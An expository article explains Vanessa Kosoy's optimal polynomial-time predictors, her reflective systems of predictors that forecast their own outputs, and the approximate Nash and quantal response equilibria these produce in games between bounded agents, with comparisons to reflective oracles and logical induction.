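# Vanessa Kosoy's reflective systems of optimal predictors and the game equilibria they produce

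## Background: the best guess an efficient algorithm can make

An optimal predictor is an efficient algorithm for estimating quantities that it has no time to compute. Its average squared error is the lowest that any efficient algorithm can reach, to within an amount that vanishes in the limit. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, developed the idea to assign probabilities to mathematical questions whose answers are fixed but too hard to compute. In 2016 she extended it to predictors of quantities that depend on the predictions themselves, as when the players of a game try to predict one another.

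*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) motivates the definition with a bet about a passing car's number plate, 7614829. A friend, who is plainly guessing, claims that the number is composite and offers odds of ten to one. Factorising it in one's head is hopeless, but some checks are easy. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln n of the numbers near n is prime, which gives a probability of roughly 0.06 here. The number is odd, which doubles the chance. It is not a multiple of 3, which multiplies the chance by 3/2, and not a multiple of 5, which multiplies it by 5/4. The resulting estimate is about 22% (nearer 24% without the early rounding), above the one in eleven needed to break even. One should therefore take the bet, although it loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

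The 22% is hard to interpret as a probability. It can't be a frequency, because this number is composite every time. Classical Bayesian probability doesn't help either, because it treats all uncertainty as missing information, and the digits on the plate already contain all the information needed to settle the question. The bettor lacks computing time. Earlier writers had tried to assign probabilities to sentences of formal logic, including ones like "there are no odd perfect numbers", where a bet might never pay out. Kosoy and Appel start instead from families of questions with definite numerical answers, and treat a probability as an approximate solution, judged by how well it predicts those answers.

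### The definition

How well a method of guessing performs depends on the questions it is given, since a method that does well on random seven-digit numbers may do badly on products of two large primes. A *word ensemble* μ specifies how questions are drawn by giving a probability distribution μᵏ over bit strings for each problem size k. An *estimation problem* (f, μ) adds a function f that assigns each string x its true answer, here a number between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no questions, f takes only the values 0 and 1.

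A predictor P takes the string x and two indices, the problem size k and the computing budget j. Its running time must stay below some polynomial in k and j. The indices are separate because the right estimate for a fixed question changes with the time available. With a few more seconds, the bettor could try dividing by 7 and 11, and with enough time the estimate would settle at 0 or 1. P may also use random bits and a short advice string, described below.

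P is an *optimal predictor* for (f, μ) when, for every rival Q under the same limits, there is a small error term δ such that

E[(Pᵏʲ(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Qᵏʲ(x) − f(x))²] + δ(k, j).

The averages run over strings x from μᵏ and over the coin tosses. Without δ the definition would be useless, because a competing algorithm can always store a finite table of correct answers and do better at a few sizes. The choice of *error space* determines how small δ must be. An error space is a set of bounded, non-negative functions that contains the sum of any two members, every non-negative function smaller than a member, and 2⁻ʰ for some polynomial h. For problems with a single index, one example is the set of negligible functions, which shrink faster than 1/kᵈ for every d.

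The number plate example doesn't strictly fit this framework, because primality testing has a polynomial-time algorithm, so an optimal predictor for primes can compute the answer instead of guessing. Kosoy and Appel note this and suggest that the example would work under a narrower notion of efficiency.

*Advice* is a string that depends on k and j but not on the question x. In the version used here, its length is at most a constant times log k + log j. It models the result of very long work done beforehand, a short hint for questions of a given size that lets the predictor answer each one quickly. This interpretation fits less well when no algorithm could compute the hint, which the definition allows. More advice widens the choice of predictors, but it also strengthens every competing predictor that P has to match.

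The choice of squared error matters because an algorithm minimizes its expected squared error by reporting its actual estimate. Suppose that, as far as an efficient algorithm can tell, the answer is 1 with probability p. A guess q then has expected squared error p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is lowest at q = p. For example, if p = 0.22, the expected squared error is about 0.17 for a guess of 0.22, 0.22 for a guess of 0, and 0.25 for a guess of 0.5. Expected absolute error would be lowest for a guess of 0, which discards the probability the bettor needed. The squared error on any one string is at most 1, even for a confident mistake, so an optimal predictor may output exactly 1 on some rare string whose true answer is 0.

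### Errors that no efficient test can find

Most of the theory relies on one property, *orthogonality*. Let S be any bounded, efficient test, which can depend on both the question and the prediction. If P is optimal, then E[(P − f)S] is close to zero. This means that no efficient test can identify, better than chance, where P is too high and where it is too low.

The proof turns a successful test into a better predictor. Take the rival Q = P − tS, which nudges P in the direction that the test recommends. Writing out the definition of optimality for this rival gives

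2t · E[(P − f)S] ≤ t² · E[S²] + δ.

Setting t to plus or minus √δ shows that the correlation is at most a constant times √δ. Since δ depends on the rival and therefore on t, the full proof rounds t to a power of two, stores the exponent as advice, and bounds all these rivals at once. This argument weakens the bound from δ to order √δ. The converse holds without such a loss, so a predictor that passes every efficient test to within the error space is optimal.

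In the number plate example, suppose a bettor says 22% for every number with no factor of 2, 3 or 5. One in seven of these numbers is a multiple of 7, and the bettor overshoots by 0.22 on each of those. The test "is it divisible by 7?" therefore correlates with the error, at 0.22/7 or about 0.03. The bettor can correct this by saying 0 for the multiples of 7 and raising the rest by a factor of 7/6, to about 26%. An optimal predictor has no such improvements left that are easy to compute, apart from ones whose gain tends to zero.

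A one-way function g is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. Suppose an algorithm is given g(x) and y, where x and y are random strings of k bits each, and must guess the parity of the bits of x at the positions where y has a 1. (If x = 1011 and y = 0110, those bits are 0 and 1, and the parity is 1.) When g is one-to-one, g(x) and y determine the answer. Yet by a theorem of Goldreich and Levin, no efficient algorithm guesses it noticeably better than a coin toss, and cryptographers call such a bit *hard-core*. Kosoy and Appel prove that the constant 1/2 is then an optimal predictor. Its squared error is always 1/4. If some efficient Q had an error of at most 1/4 − ε/kᵈ at infinitely many sizes, a guesser could answer 1 with probability Q and 0 otherwise. It would be wrong with probability at most √(1/4 − ε/kᵈ), which is below 1/2 − ε/kᵈ, so the bit would not be hard-core. If one-way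 functions exist, this is a clear example of a fixed mathematical fact with probability one half.

Orthogonality also makes optimal predictors behave much like ordinary expected values. Using "does P lie between a and b?" as the test shows that P is calibrated. Among the questions that receive a prediction in that band, the average true answer lies between a and b, up to an error of √(ε/α), where ε belongs to the error space and α is the share of questions in the band. If ε = 0.0001, the margin is about 0.014 for a band that holds half the questions and 0.1 for a band that holds one in a hundred, so the calibration guarantee is weak for rare predictions. Optimal predictors are also additive. If P₁ and P₂ pass every test for f₁ and f₂, then P₁ + P₂ passes every test for f₁ + f₂, because the errors add.

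Two optimal predictors P and P′ for the same problem must also nearly agree. Using their difference P − P′ as a test against each of them and subtracting the results shows that E[(P − P′)²] is small. This agreement holds only on average over μᵏ, so the two can differ by any amount on strings that μᵏ almost never produces. That causes a problem for estimates conditional on something that turns out to be false.

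### When an optimal predictor exists

With logarithmic advice, every estimation problem has an optimal predictor, even when f is uncomputable. In the construction, the advice for each k and j is the short program that has the lowest squared error on μᵏ when run for j steps, and the predictor runs that program.

The difficulty is that a rival may use polynomially more time, say jᶜ steps. At particular budgets this can help a great deal, for instance if the answer becomes computable just between j and jᶜ. But raising j to the power c only adds the constant log c to log log j. On a log-log scale the rival is a fixed distance ahead, and since the best achievable error only falls as the budget grows, and never below zero, the rival's total gain along the whole scale is bounded. Kosoy and Appel build their error space around this fact. In the notation used here, it contains the bounded functions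 δ for which

Σ δ(k, j) / (j log j) ≤ M · log log p(k),

where the sum runs over all j from 2 upwards, for some constant M and polynomial p.

This is a weak kind of smallness because it controls only an average over an enormous range of budgets. In a comment on Kosoy's post *Optimal predictor schemes*, which uses a closely related error space, a reader asked how fast j has to grow with k for the error to go to zero. The answer was that no growth rate guarantees it, and that one has to average over budgets. The error space also doesn't distinguish polynomial from quasi-polynomial time (2 to the power of a polynomial in log k), so anything computable in quasi-polynomial time counts as fully known.

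Without advice, a problem may have no optimal predictor, even when the predictor is compared only with other algorithms that lack advice. Suppose all questions of size k share one yes-or-no answer, so that a single bit of advice per size solves the problem perfectly. If a predictor P without advice were optimal among algorithms without advice, it would also have to match every algorithm that uses one bit, because the bit only selects between two algorithms that P already matches. P would then have to be nearly perfect too, which is impossible if no efficient algorithm can work out the shared answers without advice.

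An optimal predictor can be constructed for problems where one can efficiently generate questions together with (on average) correct answers, as an examiner might by writing the solution first. The predictor generates about (log j)² solved examples, tries every program of length about log j on them, and runs the one with the lowest error. It needs no advice beyond what the generator uses. However, MIRI conceded in *New paper*, its December 2016 announcement of the work, that practical optimal predictors without advice are known to exist only in very special cases. The general existence theorem is best read as a tool for reasoning about bounded agents, and it does not show how to build one.

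### From fixed questions to questions about the predictor

Kosoy worked most of this out in posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The earliest definitions had no budget index, and some problems then had no optimal predictor; *Quasi-optimal predictors* gives an example of a problem that has only a weaker substitute. *Optimal predictor schemes*, online by August 2015, added the index j, which made an optimal predictor scheme exist for every problem. *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* extended this result to short advice strings. In *Reflection with optimal predictors*, from 2016, Kosoy dropped the word "scheme" and used "optimal predictor" for the version with two indices. Kosoy's 2016 paper renamed the object again, as an optimal polynomial-time estimator, and called the error space a fall space. The journal version, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, appeared in the logic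 journal FLAP in 2020. The paper mentions the results on self-reference only in its closing discussion, so their proofs have to be read in the posts.

Those results deal with the assumption, used throughout so far, that f is fixed before anyone chooses P. The existence proof picks the program with the lowest error against f. If f depends on the source code of P, choosing a program changes f, and the program that was best against the old f may be poor against the new one. This is normal in a game, where what I should expect from my opponent depends on what my opponent expects from me.

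An answer already existed for agents with unlimited computing power. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an idealised device O that answers questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult O themselves. A query consists of a threshold p and a program M that halts with probability one and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

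The oracle's freedom to randomize when the probability is exactly one half lets it avoid the liar paradox. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above one half, 1 − q would be below it, so the oracle would always have to answer 0, which is a contradiction. A q below one half fails in the same way. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the conditions for all such queries at once, and that agents who use it to choose their actions play a Nash equilibrium.

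No computer could run such an oracle. Kosoy gets the same kind of consistency among predictors that run in polynomial time by letting the advice be random.

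## Predictors whose subject depends on their own predictions

Suppose the quantity to predict is 1 if the predictor outputs less than 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A program that always gives the same output will miss by at least 1/2. Kosoy's 2016 post on reflection handles such cases by drawing the predictor's advice at random and comparing its predictions with the true value averaged over all draws.

### Reflective systems

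A reflective system is a triple (Σ, f, μ). Σ is a set of labels, one for each function that needs a predictor. For each label n, a word ensemble μₙ supplies the questions and a function fₙ gives the true answers, which lie between 0 and 1. Unlike the functions considered so far, fₙ takes as input both the question x and a list of programs, with one entry for every combination of label, problem size k and time budget j. Each entry holds a predictor's source code, including its advice, and the number of coins it tosses. Kosoy sets no limit on how hard fₙ may be to compute.

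Each fₙ must be continuous in the list of programs. This means that for any question, list and tolerance ε, finitely many entries in the list determine the value of fₙ to within ε, whatever the other entries are. fₙ may still jump when a single program changes, because two different programs don't count as close to each other, however similar their outputs. The self-defeating function above is continuous if it uses the predictor at one particular size and budget.

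A function that depends on infinitely many budgets at once can violate the condition, and then there may be no optimal predictor. For example, suppose there is one question per size, and the true answer is 1 if the lower limit of the predictor's average output over ever larger budgets is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The average weights budgets as in the error space. The draws of advice at different budgets are independent, so this lower limit falls on the same side of 1/2 with probability one. The true answer is therefore a fixed bit, which a rival predictor can store as advice. An optimal predictor would have to approach that bit on average, but if it did, the bit would take the opposite value.

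Now put a collection of predictors P in place, with independent random advice for every label, size and budget. Each draw a of all the advice gives a definite list of programs P[a], and so a definite answer fₙ(x, P[a]). The truth that Pₙ has to predict is the average over draws:

R[P]ₙ(x) = E[fₙ(x, P[a])].

P is an *optimal predictor system* when every Pₙ is an optimal predictor, in the ordinary sense, for the function R[P]ₙ and the word ensemble μₙ. The definition compares Pₙ with its rivals on how well they predict this same R[P]ₙ, even if replacing Pₙ with a rival would change that function.

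### A prediction that defeats itself

Suppose outputs are restricted to multiples of 0.01 and the self-defeating function is applied to a single question and budget. If the predictor always outputs 0.49, the truth is 1 and the squared error is 0.51² = 0.2601. If it always outputs 0.50, the truth is 0 and the squared error is 0.25. Neither output is optimal, because a rival that outputs 1 in the first case or 0 in the second makes no error.

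With random advice, the predictor can output 0.49 with probability 0.495 and 0.50 otherwise. The truth is 1 when the output is 0.49 and 0 when it is 0.50, so the average truth is 0.495. Both outputs are 0.005 away from this average, which makes the squared error 0.000025, and no other multiple of 0.01 is closer. This is the only solution. If the average truth were below 0.495, an optimal predictor would always output less than 1/2, so the average truth would be 1. If it were above 0.495, an optimal predictor would always output at least 1/2, so the average truth would be 0.

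The error is this small only because the definition uses the average truth. The same predictor has a mean squared error of about 0.255 (0.495 × 0.2601 + 0.505 × 0.25) against the truth that its own draw produces. An optimal predictor system therefore can't forecast what one particular program will bring about. Its forecasts suit cases where the predicting program and the programs that affect the outcome are drawn separately.

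Tossing coins at run time doesn't solve the problem, because fₙ receives the program before the coins land. It can compute the program's average output and jump when that average crosses 1/2. Random advice varies the program itself. If f were fixed, this would add nothing, because at least one advice string does as well as the average, and the predictor could use that string every time. Here f depends on the program, so always using one string changes the truth. If the predictor keeps only the string that gives 0.49, the average truth rises from 0.495 to 1.

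The jump at 1/2 makes randomness necessary. If the truth were instead 1 − p for a prediction p, the predictor could always output 1/2 and make no error.

A reflective system can also have several solutions. For example, suppose the truth is 1 when the output is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Always outputting 0 is then optimal, and so is always outputting 1. A third solution outputs 0.50 with probability 0.495 and 0.49 otherwise. Two optimal predictors for the same problem must nearly agree, but these solutions can differ because changing the predictor here changes the truth, and therefore the problem. Kosoy's theorems don't determine which solution to expect.

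### Why an optimal predictor system always exists

Kosoy's first theorem is that every reflective system has an optimal predictor system. The proof resembles the standard proof that games have Nash equilibria, with short programs in place of moves.

At budget j, the available programs are the first j bit strings, ordered by length and then alphabetically, and each runs for j steps. The strings are about log j bits long, so logarithmic advice is enough to name one. A profile is a choice of probability distribution over these programs for every label, size and budget. The set of profiles is convex, because the average of two profiles is a profile. It is also compact, by Tychonoff's theorem, even though a profile contains infinitely many distributions.

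A profile determines the probability of each list of programs, and therefore the distribution of the answers fₙ(x, P[a]). For each label, size and budget, each program then has an expected squared error against an answer from an independent draw. A best response is a distribution that puts all its weight on the programs with the lowest error. At least one exists because there are finitely many programs, and any mixture of best responses is also a best response. Because f is continuous, the errors vary continuously with the profile, so a limit of best responses is a best response to the limiting profile. These are the conditions of the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, an infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem, which implies that some profile is a best response to itself.

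The definition of optimality uses the error against the average answer, while the best responses minimize the error against an answer from a single draw. The two errors differ by the variance of the answer, which is the same for every program, so the same programs minimize both. In the grid example, the error against an independent draw is 0.25, of which 0.249975 is variance.

The remaining case is a rival with more computing time. A polynomial-time rival and its advice together form a short program, so the rival is among the candidates once the budget reaches some polynomial in k and j. From that budget on, the predictor does at least as well as the rival did at budget j. Averaging over budgets then makes the delay negligible, as it does for a fixed f.

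### When fixed advice is enough

Kosoy interprets random advice as the result of a randomized computation done beforehand. Her second theorem gives conditions under which one fixed advice string for each size and budget will do. There must be finitely many functions, and each may depend only on the predictors' outputs, averaged over their coin tosses, and not on other features of their source code. The dependence must also be smooth. If the predictions change from q to q′, the mean squared change in fₙ can be at most

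c · D(q, q′)^α,

where D is the mean squared difference between the predictions, and c > 0 and 0 < α ≤ 1 are constants that work for every problem size. This is a Hölder-type condition. The average in D runs over the labels, the questions and a range of budgets.

For example, if the truth is one minus the average prediction over that range of budgets, the condition holds with c = α = 1. The self-defeating function fails the condition, and would fail it even if it depended on the same average. Moving every prediction from 0.4999 to 0.5000 would then give D = 10⁻⁸ and change the truth by 1. Smaller moves to 0.5000 would also change the truth by 1, so no choice of c and α works.

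The proof starts with the random system from the first theorem and keeps, for each label, size and budget, only the advice string with the lowest error. The resulting predictors are optimal for the truth determined by the random system, so they nearly agree with the random predictors. By the smoothness condition, switching to the new predictors changes the truth only slightly, so they are also optimal for the new truth. The resulting bound is weaker, because the error terms belong to the original error space only after being raised to some power.

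Neither theorem provides a way to find the predictors. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable profile exists but gives no procedure for computing it. As with a fixed f, the advice may be uncomputable, and Kosoy and Appel call such predictors only "semi-realistic". The first theorem establishes that self-reference creates no additional obstacle to existence, provided that the advice is allowed to be random and the functions are continuous.

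### Logical induction

In September 2016, another group at MIRI published a method that also handles questions about its own answers. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of formal logic and revises them every day, while a theorem prover gradually releases proven sentences. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A trader is a polynomial-time procedure that each day produces a rule for how much to buy or sell at any given prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. Prices that no such trader can exploit satisfy the *logical induction criterion*.

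One of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples is very close to the self-defeating function. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 1/2. They prove that the price of χₙ converges to 1/2 as n grows. (With any other threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, it converges to p.) Each sentence is either true or false, so a price near 1/2 still misses by about a half. But the share of true sentences so far keeps returning to values near 1/2, and no efficient trader can profit from a pattern in when the price falls just below the threshold. The errors cancel over many days, whereas with Kosoy's predictors they cancel over many draws of the advice.

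The prices depend on the traders' trades, which in turn depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity by requiring each trader's purchases to vary continuously with the prices. They combine the traders into one large trader, with limits on how much each can lose. They then adjust each price by adding the number of shares the combined trader would buy, and keep the result between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit.

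For example, a trader that buys 1/2 − v shares of χₙ at price v moves every price to 1/2, so 1/2 is the fixed point. A trader that buys one share when the price is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise moves prices below 1/2 to 1 and all others to 0, so there is no fixed point. The truth value of χₙ jumps at 1/2 in both cases, but the number of shares traded jumps there only in the second.

Each day's trades involve finitely many sentences, so a computer can find suitable prices by brute-force search. The prices only need to be close enough to the fixed point that the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n. Such a search can't find Kosoy's fixed point, which covers infinitely many distributions at once and depends on functions that may be uncomputable.

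Logical induction therefore has a clear advantage in computability. It needs no advice, and a computer could run it in principle, although "Logical Induction" calls the running time "abysmal". Kosoy's predictors answer each question in polynomial time, but only after someone has supplied the advice, and that time excludes the work of producing it.

The guarantee for an optimal predictor concerns its average error on questions from a particular distribution. Logical induction has no such distribution, and its guarantees concern sequences of sentences over time. They also cover sentences that no one can prove or refute, which fall outside Kosoy's framework unless someone specifies an answer for them.

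Neither theory gives a bound on how soon its predictions become good. For optimal predictors, the error bound controls only an average over budgets. For logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can bound how long the price of every provable sentence takes to get close to 1. With such a function, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by checking whether its price got close to 1 within the bound, but no algorithm can decide provability in general.

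### Forecasting an environment that reacts

In January 2017, Kosoy's *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* reformulated this market method to cover events outside logic, such as sequences of real numbers. A paper followed in May on forecasting in environments too complex for any of the forecaster's hypotheses to describe fully.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) centers on hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. Suppose that in a sequence of bits, every second bit repeats the one before it, and nothing is known about the others. The *incomplete model* is then the set of all probability distributions over sequences in which the repetition holds. More generally, an incomplete model is any convex set of probability distributions over sequences. Similarly, if a sensor with three possible readings outputs a uniformly random one 30% of the time,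 each reading has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring. The distributions that satisfy this bound form another incomplete model.

Kosoy proves that, under mild technical conditions, for any countable collection of incomplete models, a single forecaster converges to every model in the collection that is true of the environment. The proof replaces traders with gamblers who bet on the sequence at odds that are fair according to the forecast. For instance, if the forecast gives a 0.3 probability that the next bit is 1, a one-unit bet on 1 gains 0.7 or loses 0.3. The forecaster chooses its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group cannot profit, and the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem again shows that such probabilities exist.

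The environment may react to the forecast, as long as it still satisfies the model. For example, suppose each unrestricted bit is 1 exactly when the forecast gives 1 a probability below 1/2. The forecaster cannot predict these bits well, but it still learns that the following bits repeat them. The forecaster's goal is weaker than optimal prediction, since it only has to get right what some model in the collection specifies. Kosoy also leaves computing time out of this paper, so the result doesn't replace the theory of bounded predictors.

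*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) approaches the same kind of problem starting from Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by combining hypotheses and giving simpler ones more weight. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even the rule about repeated bits. A reflective oracle lets a hypothesis include the predictor's own forecasts. Kusum uses this to turn a partial rule into a complete hypothesis, which follows the rule wherever the rule makes a prediction and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else.

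The predictor's total logarithmic loss then exceeds that of the completed hypothesis by at most (K + C) ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis from the forecasts, and C is a constant. For example, if K + C = 100 and the rule is always right, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less for at most 100 of the bits the rule covers. This holds however the other bits are generated. The predictor is still uncomputable, but some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning that a computer can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, with no computable guarantee of how fast.

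## Games between agents that predict one another

In a game, each player's best move depends on what the others will do, so the players try to predict one another. In *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, Kosoy gives every player an optimal predictor and proves that their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The players follow causal decision theory (CDT), which rates an action by the consequences it would cause. When all players move at once, each compares its own actions while holding the others' behaviour fixed.

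### How the estimates depend on one another

A *distributional game* has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a word ensemble μ that supplies a string x. Every player sees x, which determines each player's payoff, between 0 and 1, for every combination of actions. Each string therefore defines an ordinary game, but the players may not have time to compute its payoff table from x. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action given x, possibly at random, and its value is the average payoff over x.

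Each player has one predictor, which takes a string x and one of the player's actions and estimates the player's expected payoff from that action, given how the others behave. To act, a player draws a time budget j at random, along with the advice and coin tosses for that budget. The player then uses the predictor to estimate the payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, choosing at random among exact ties.

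Alice's estimates determine her strategy, her strategy affects the true value of Bob's actions, and Bob's estimates of those values determine his behaviour, which Alice is trying to predict. The payoff functions therefore form a reflective system. They are continuous in the required sense because only finitely many budgets can occur at any one problem size. The general existence theorem then guarantees optimal predictors for all the players at once.

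An optimal predictor system forecasts only an average over draws of advice. This matters little here because the players draw their advice independently, and an opponent's mixed strategy is exactly such an average.

### Why the highest estimate is a good choice

Theorem 1 of the post covers a single player choosing among finitely many actions. Write fₐ for the true payoff of action a and Pₐ for its optimal predictor. Let M be the strategy of taking the action with the highest estimate, and let A be any efficient rival strategy. Then

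E[f_M] ≈ E[P_M] ≥ E[P_A] ≈ E[f_A].

The inequality in the middle holds because M always chooses the action with the highest estimate. The two approximations follow from orthogonality. Whether A chooses action a can be tested efficiently, so Pₐ can't be much too high or too low on average over the cases where A does. Summing over the actions shows that the average estimate for A's choices is close to their average payoff, and the same argument applies to M. M therefore does at least as well as A, up to an error on the order of the square root of the predictors' error term.

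A player who chooses the action with the highest of several noisy estimates will usually expect too much. For example, suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55, which is 0.05 too high. Optimal predictors can have this bias only by a vanishing amount, because checking which estimate is higher is an efficient test that would expose a larger bias.

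### An equilibrium for players with limited time

In the game, a *resource function* φ limits each player's time budget. Kosoy (2015), in *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes*, defines the limit for problem size k as

t(k) = 2^((log k)^φ(k)),

rounded down, with logarithms to base 2. If φ were constant, this would be quasi-polynomial time. But φ tends to infinity, so the limit eventually exceeds every quasi-polynomial. The players are efficient relative to their budgets, and those budgets can be much larger than any polynomial in k. In the comments on *Optimal predictor schemes*, Kosoy describes growth just beyond quasi-polynomial as still "far from exponential", because an infinite series of growth classes lies between them.

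Players draw their budgets uniformly on a log-log scale, so a budget falls below k with probability 1/φ(k). It falls below 2^((log k)²) with probability 2/φ(k), provided φ(k) is at least 2.

Corollary 2, the main result about games, bounds how much a player can gain on average by switching strategies while everyone else's strategy stays the same. The new strategy must have the resource function φ^(1−ε), for some ε between 0 and 1. It may take any time polynomial in the corresponding limit and may use its own random advice. On average over x, the player gains at most a constant times φ^(−c), for some c > 0. This is a bounded version of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

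For the predictors that the existence theorem provides, the proof gives c as the smaller of ε and 1/2. The 1/2 comes from the square root in Theorem 1. The ε is there because, with probability φ^(−ε), the player draws a budget below the rival's limit, where the proof guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest against rivals with nearly the same resources as the player, and at ε = 0.1 the bound shrinks only as φ^(−0.1).

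Even φ^(−1/2) shrinks very slowly. Suppose the time limit t(k) may not exceed 2ᵏ, which is already far beyond anything practical. Then φ(k) can be at most log k / log log k. At k = 2⁶⁴ this is about 10.7, and φ^(−1/2) is about 0.31, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. For φ^(−1/2) to fall to 0.1, φ must reach 100, which requires a k of about 10³⁰⁰. These figures leave out an unknown constant and come from a worst-case bound, so actual players might lose much less. Still, the theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no useful figure for a game of realistic size.

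### Mixed strategies and payoffs that are too hard to compute

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins 1 if they match, and Bob wins 1 if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues use this game to explain why two deterministic players can't both predict each other. If Alice is certain to show heads, Bob will show tails, but Alice would foresee this and show tails too. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Predictors can reach it, for example, if every estimate is 0.5. Both players then face exact ties and choose at random, which makes the estimates correct.

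Fair coin tosses are not enough when the equilibrium is uneven. Suppose that matching on tails pays Alice only 0.5, and that Bob always gets 1 minus Alice's payoff. In the Nash equilibrium, both now show heads one time in three. For a worked illustration, consider one question at one budget, with predictions restricted to multiples of 0.01. The following is a consistent solution:

| | Alice | Bob |
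|---|---|---|
| True value of heads | 0.33 | 0.665 |
| True value of tails | 0.335 | 0.6675 |
| Estimate for heads | 0.33 | 0.67 with probability 0.66, otherwise 0.66 |
| Estimate for tails | 0.34 with probability 0.33, otherwise 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Resulting probability of heads | 0.335 | 0.33 |

The true value of tails for Alice lies exactly halfway between 0.33 and 0.34, so both estimates are equally good, and random advice can mix them in any proportion. When the estimate is 0.34, Alice shows tails. When it is 0.33, she faces a tie and tosses a coin. Bob mixes in the same way, using estimates for heads. These tiny differences between estimates are enough to produce the uneven mixture, with almost no loss of accuracy. Alice could gain about 0.0017 by always showing tails, and a finer grid would reduce this further.

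Limited time can also change what counts as optimal play. Suppose x determines a bit, and a player gets 1 for guessing it correctly and 0 otherwise. A player with unlimited time would always get 1. But if no strategy within the time budget can guess the bit noticeably better than a coin toss, the optimal estimate of each action's payoff is 0.5. The player then gets 0.5 on average, and switching to another strategy within the budget improves this by at most a vanishing amount.

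Since the budgets here go slightly beyond quasi-polynomial time, the bit has to be harder than the hard-core bits described earlier, which are hard only for polynomial-time algorithms. Players may also have different resource functions. If Alice's budgets are large enough to compute the bit and Bob's are not, Alice gets nearly 1 and Bob gets 0.5. Both players satisfy the equilibrium condition, because it compares each player's strategy only with strategies that use fewer resources than that player has.

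### Players that choose better actions more often

A strict maximizer can switch completely from one action to another when their estimated payoffs cross. Kosoy also studies *thermalizers*, which choose each action with probability proportional to 2^(u/T), where u is the action's estimated payoff and T > 0 is a temperature. A thermalizer approaches a strict maximizer as T falls to zero, and chooses almost evenly among actions when T is high.

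For example, with estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 and T = 0.1, the weights are 2⁶ = 64 and 2⁵ = 32, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The expected payoff is about 0.567, which is lower than the 0.6 from always taking the better action. A thermalizer maximizes *free utility*, the expected payoff plus T times the entropy of its choice. Entropy measures randomness in bits and is about 0.918 here, so the free utility is about 0.658, compared with 0.6 for always taking the better action and 0.65 for an even mixture.

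For fixed estimates, any other distribution ρ over the actions has lower free utility than the thermalizer's distribution ϑ, by exactly T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from ϑ, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Theorem 2 combines this identity with orthogonality to show that a thermalizer using optimal predictors has nearly the highest free utility of any efficient strategy. In the game, Corollary 4 gives the same kind of equilibrium as before, with free utility in place of expected payoff. The bound is weaker than in Theorem 1 because the proof takes a fourth root of the error instead of a square root.

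In return, one fixed advice string for each size and budget can be enough. A small change in the estimates changes a thermalizer's probabilities only slightly, and the theorem on fixed advice requires this kind of smoothness. If the mean squared change in one player's predictions is D, the mean squared change in another player's true payoffs is at most N/(2T) · √D, where N is the number of actions available to the player whose predictions changed.

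The factor N/(2T) grows as T falls. The earlier theorem on fixed advice required a single constant for all problem sizes, but Theorem 3 lets the factor grow slowly with k. Theorem 4 shows that fixed advice is enough if all players share the same φ and 1/T grows no faster than φ^(1/4−ε) for some ε > 0. For example, at φ = 10,000, φ^(1/4) is 10, so T must stay above roughly 0.1, up to a constant factor.

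T can still fall to zero within this limit. A choice among N actions has entropy of at most log N, so a thermalizer loses at most T log N of expected payoff, plus the vanishing error. Players with fixed advice can therefore also approach a bounded Nash equilibrium, but more slowly.

At a fixed temperature, the agents reach a logit quantal response equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. In the uneven version of matching pennies with T = 0.1, Alice shows heads about 41% of the time and Bob about 30%. At the Nash equilibrium, both would show heads one third of the time. Alice's estimates are about 0.30 for heads and 0.35 for tails, and the agents need no random advice.

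### What happens in large games

A co-author of the 2015 paper on reflective oracles commented on Kosoy's post that the theorem statements were "quite hard to follow" but that the approach might be better to work with than reflective oracles. In that case, any new complications would represent real phenomena that the simpler assumptions had hidden. Computer scientists had no polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate Nash equilibria in general games, so the commenter wanted to know what to expect when extremely rational players meet in such a game, and guessed that they would reach an equilibrium only with resources exponential in the size of the game.

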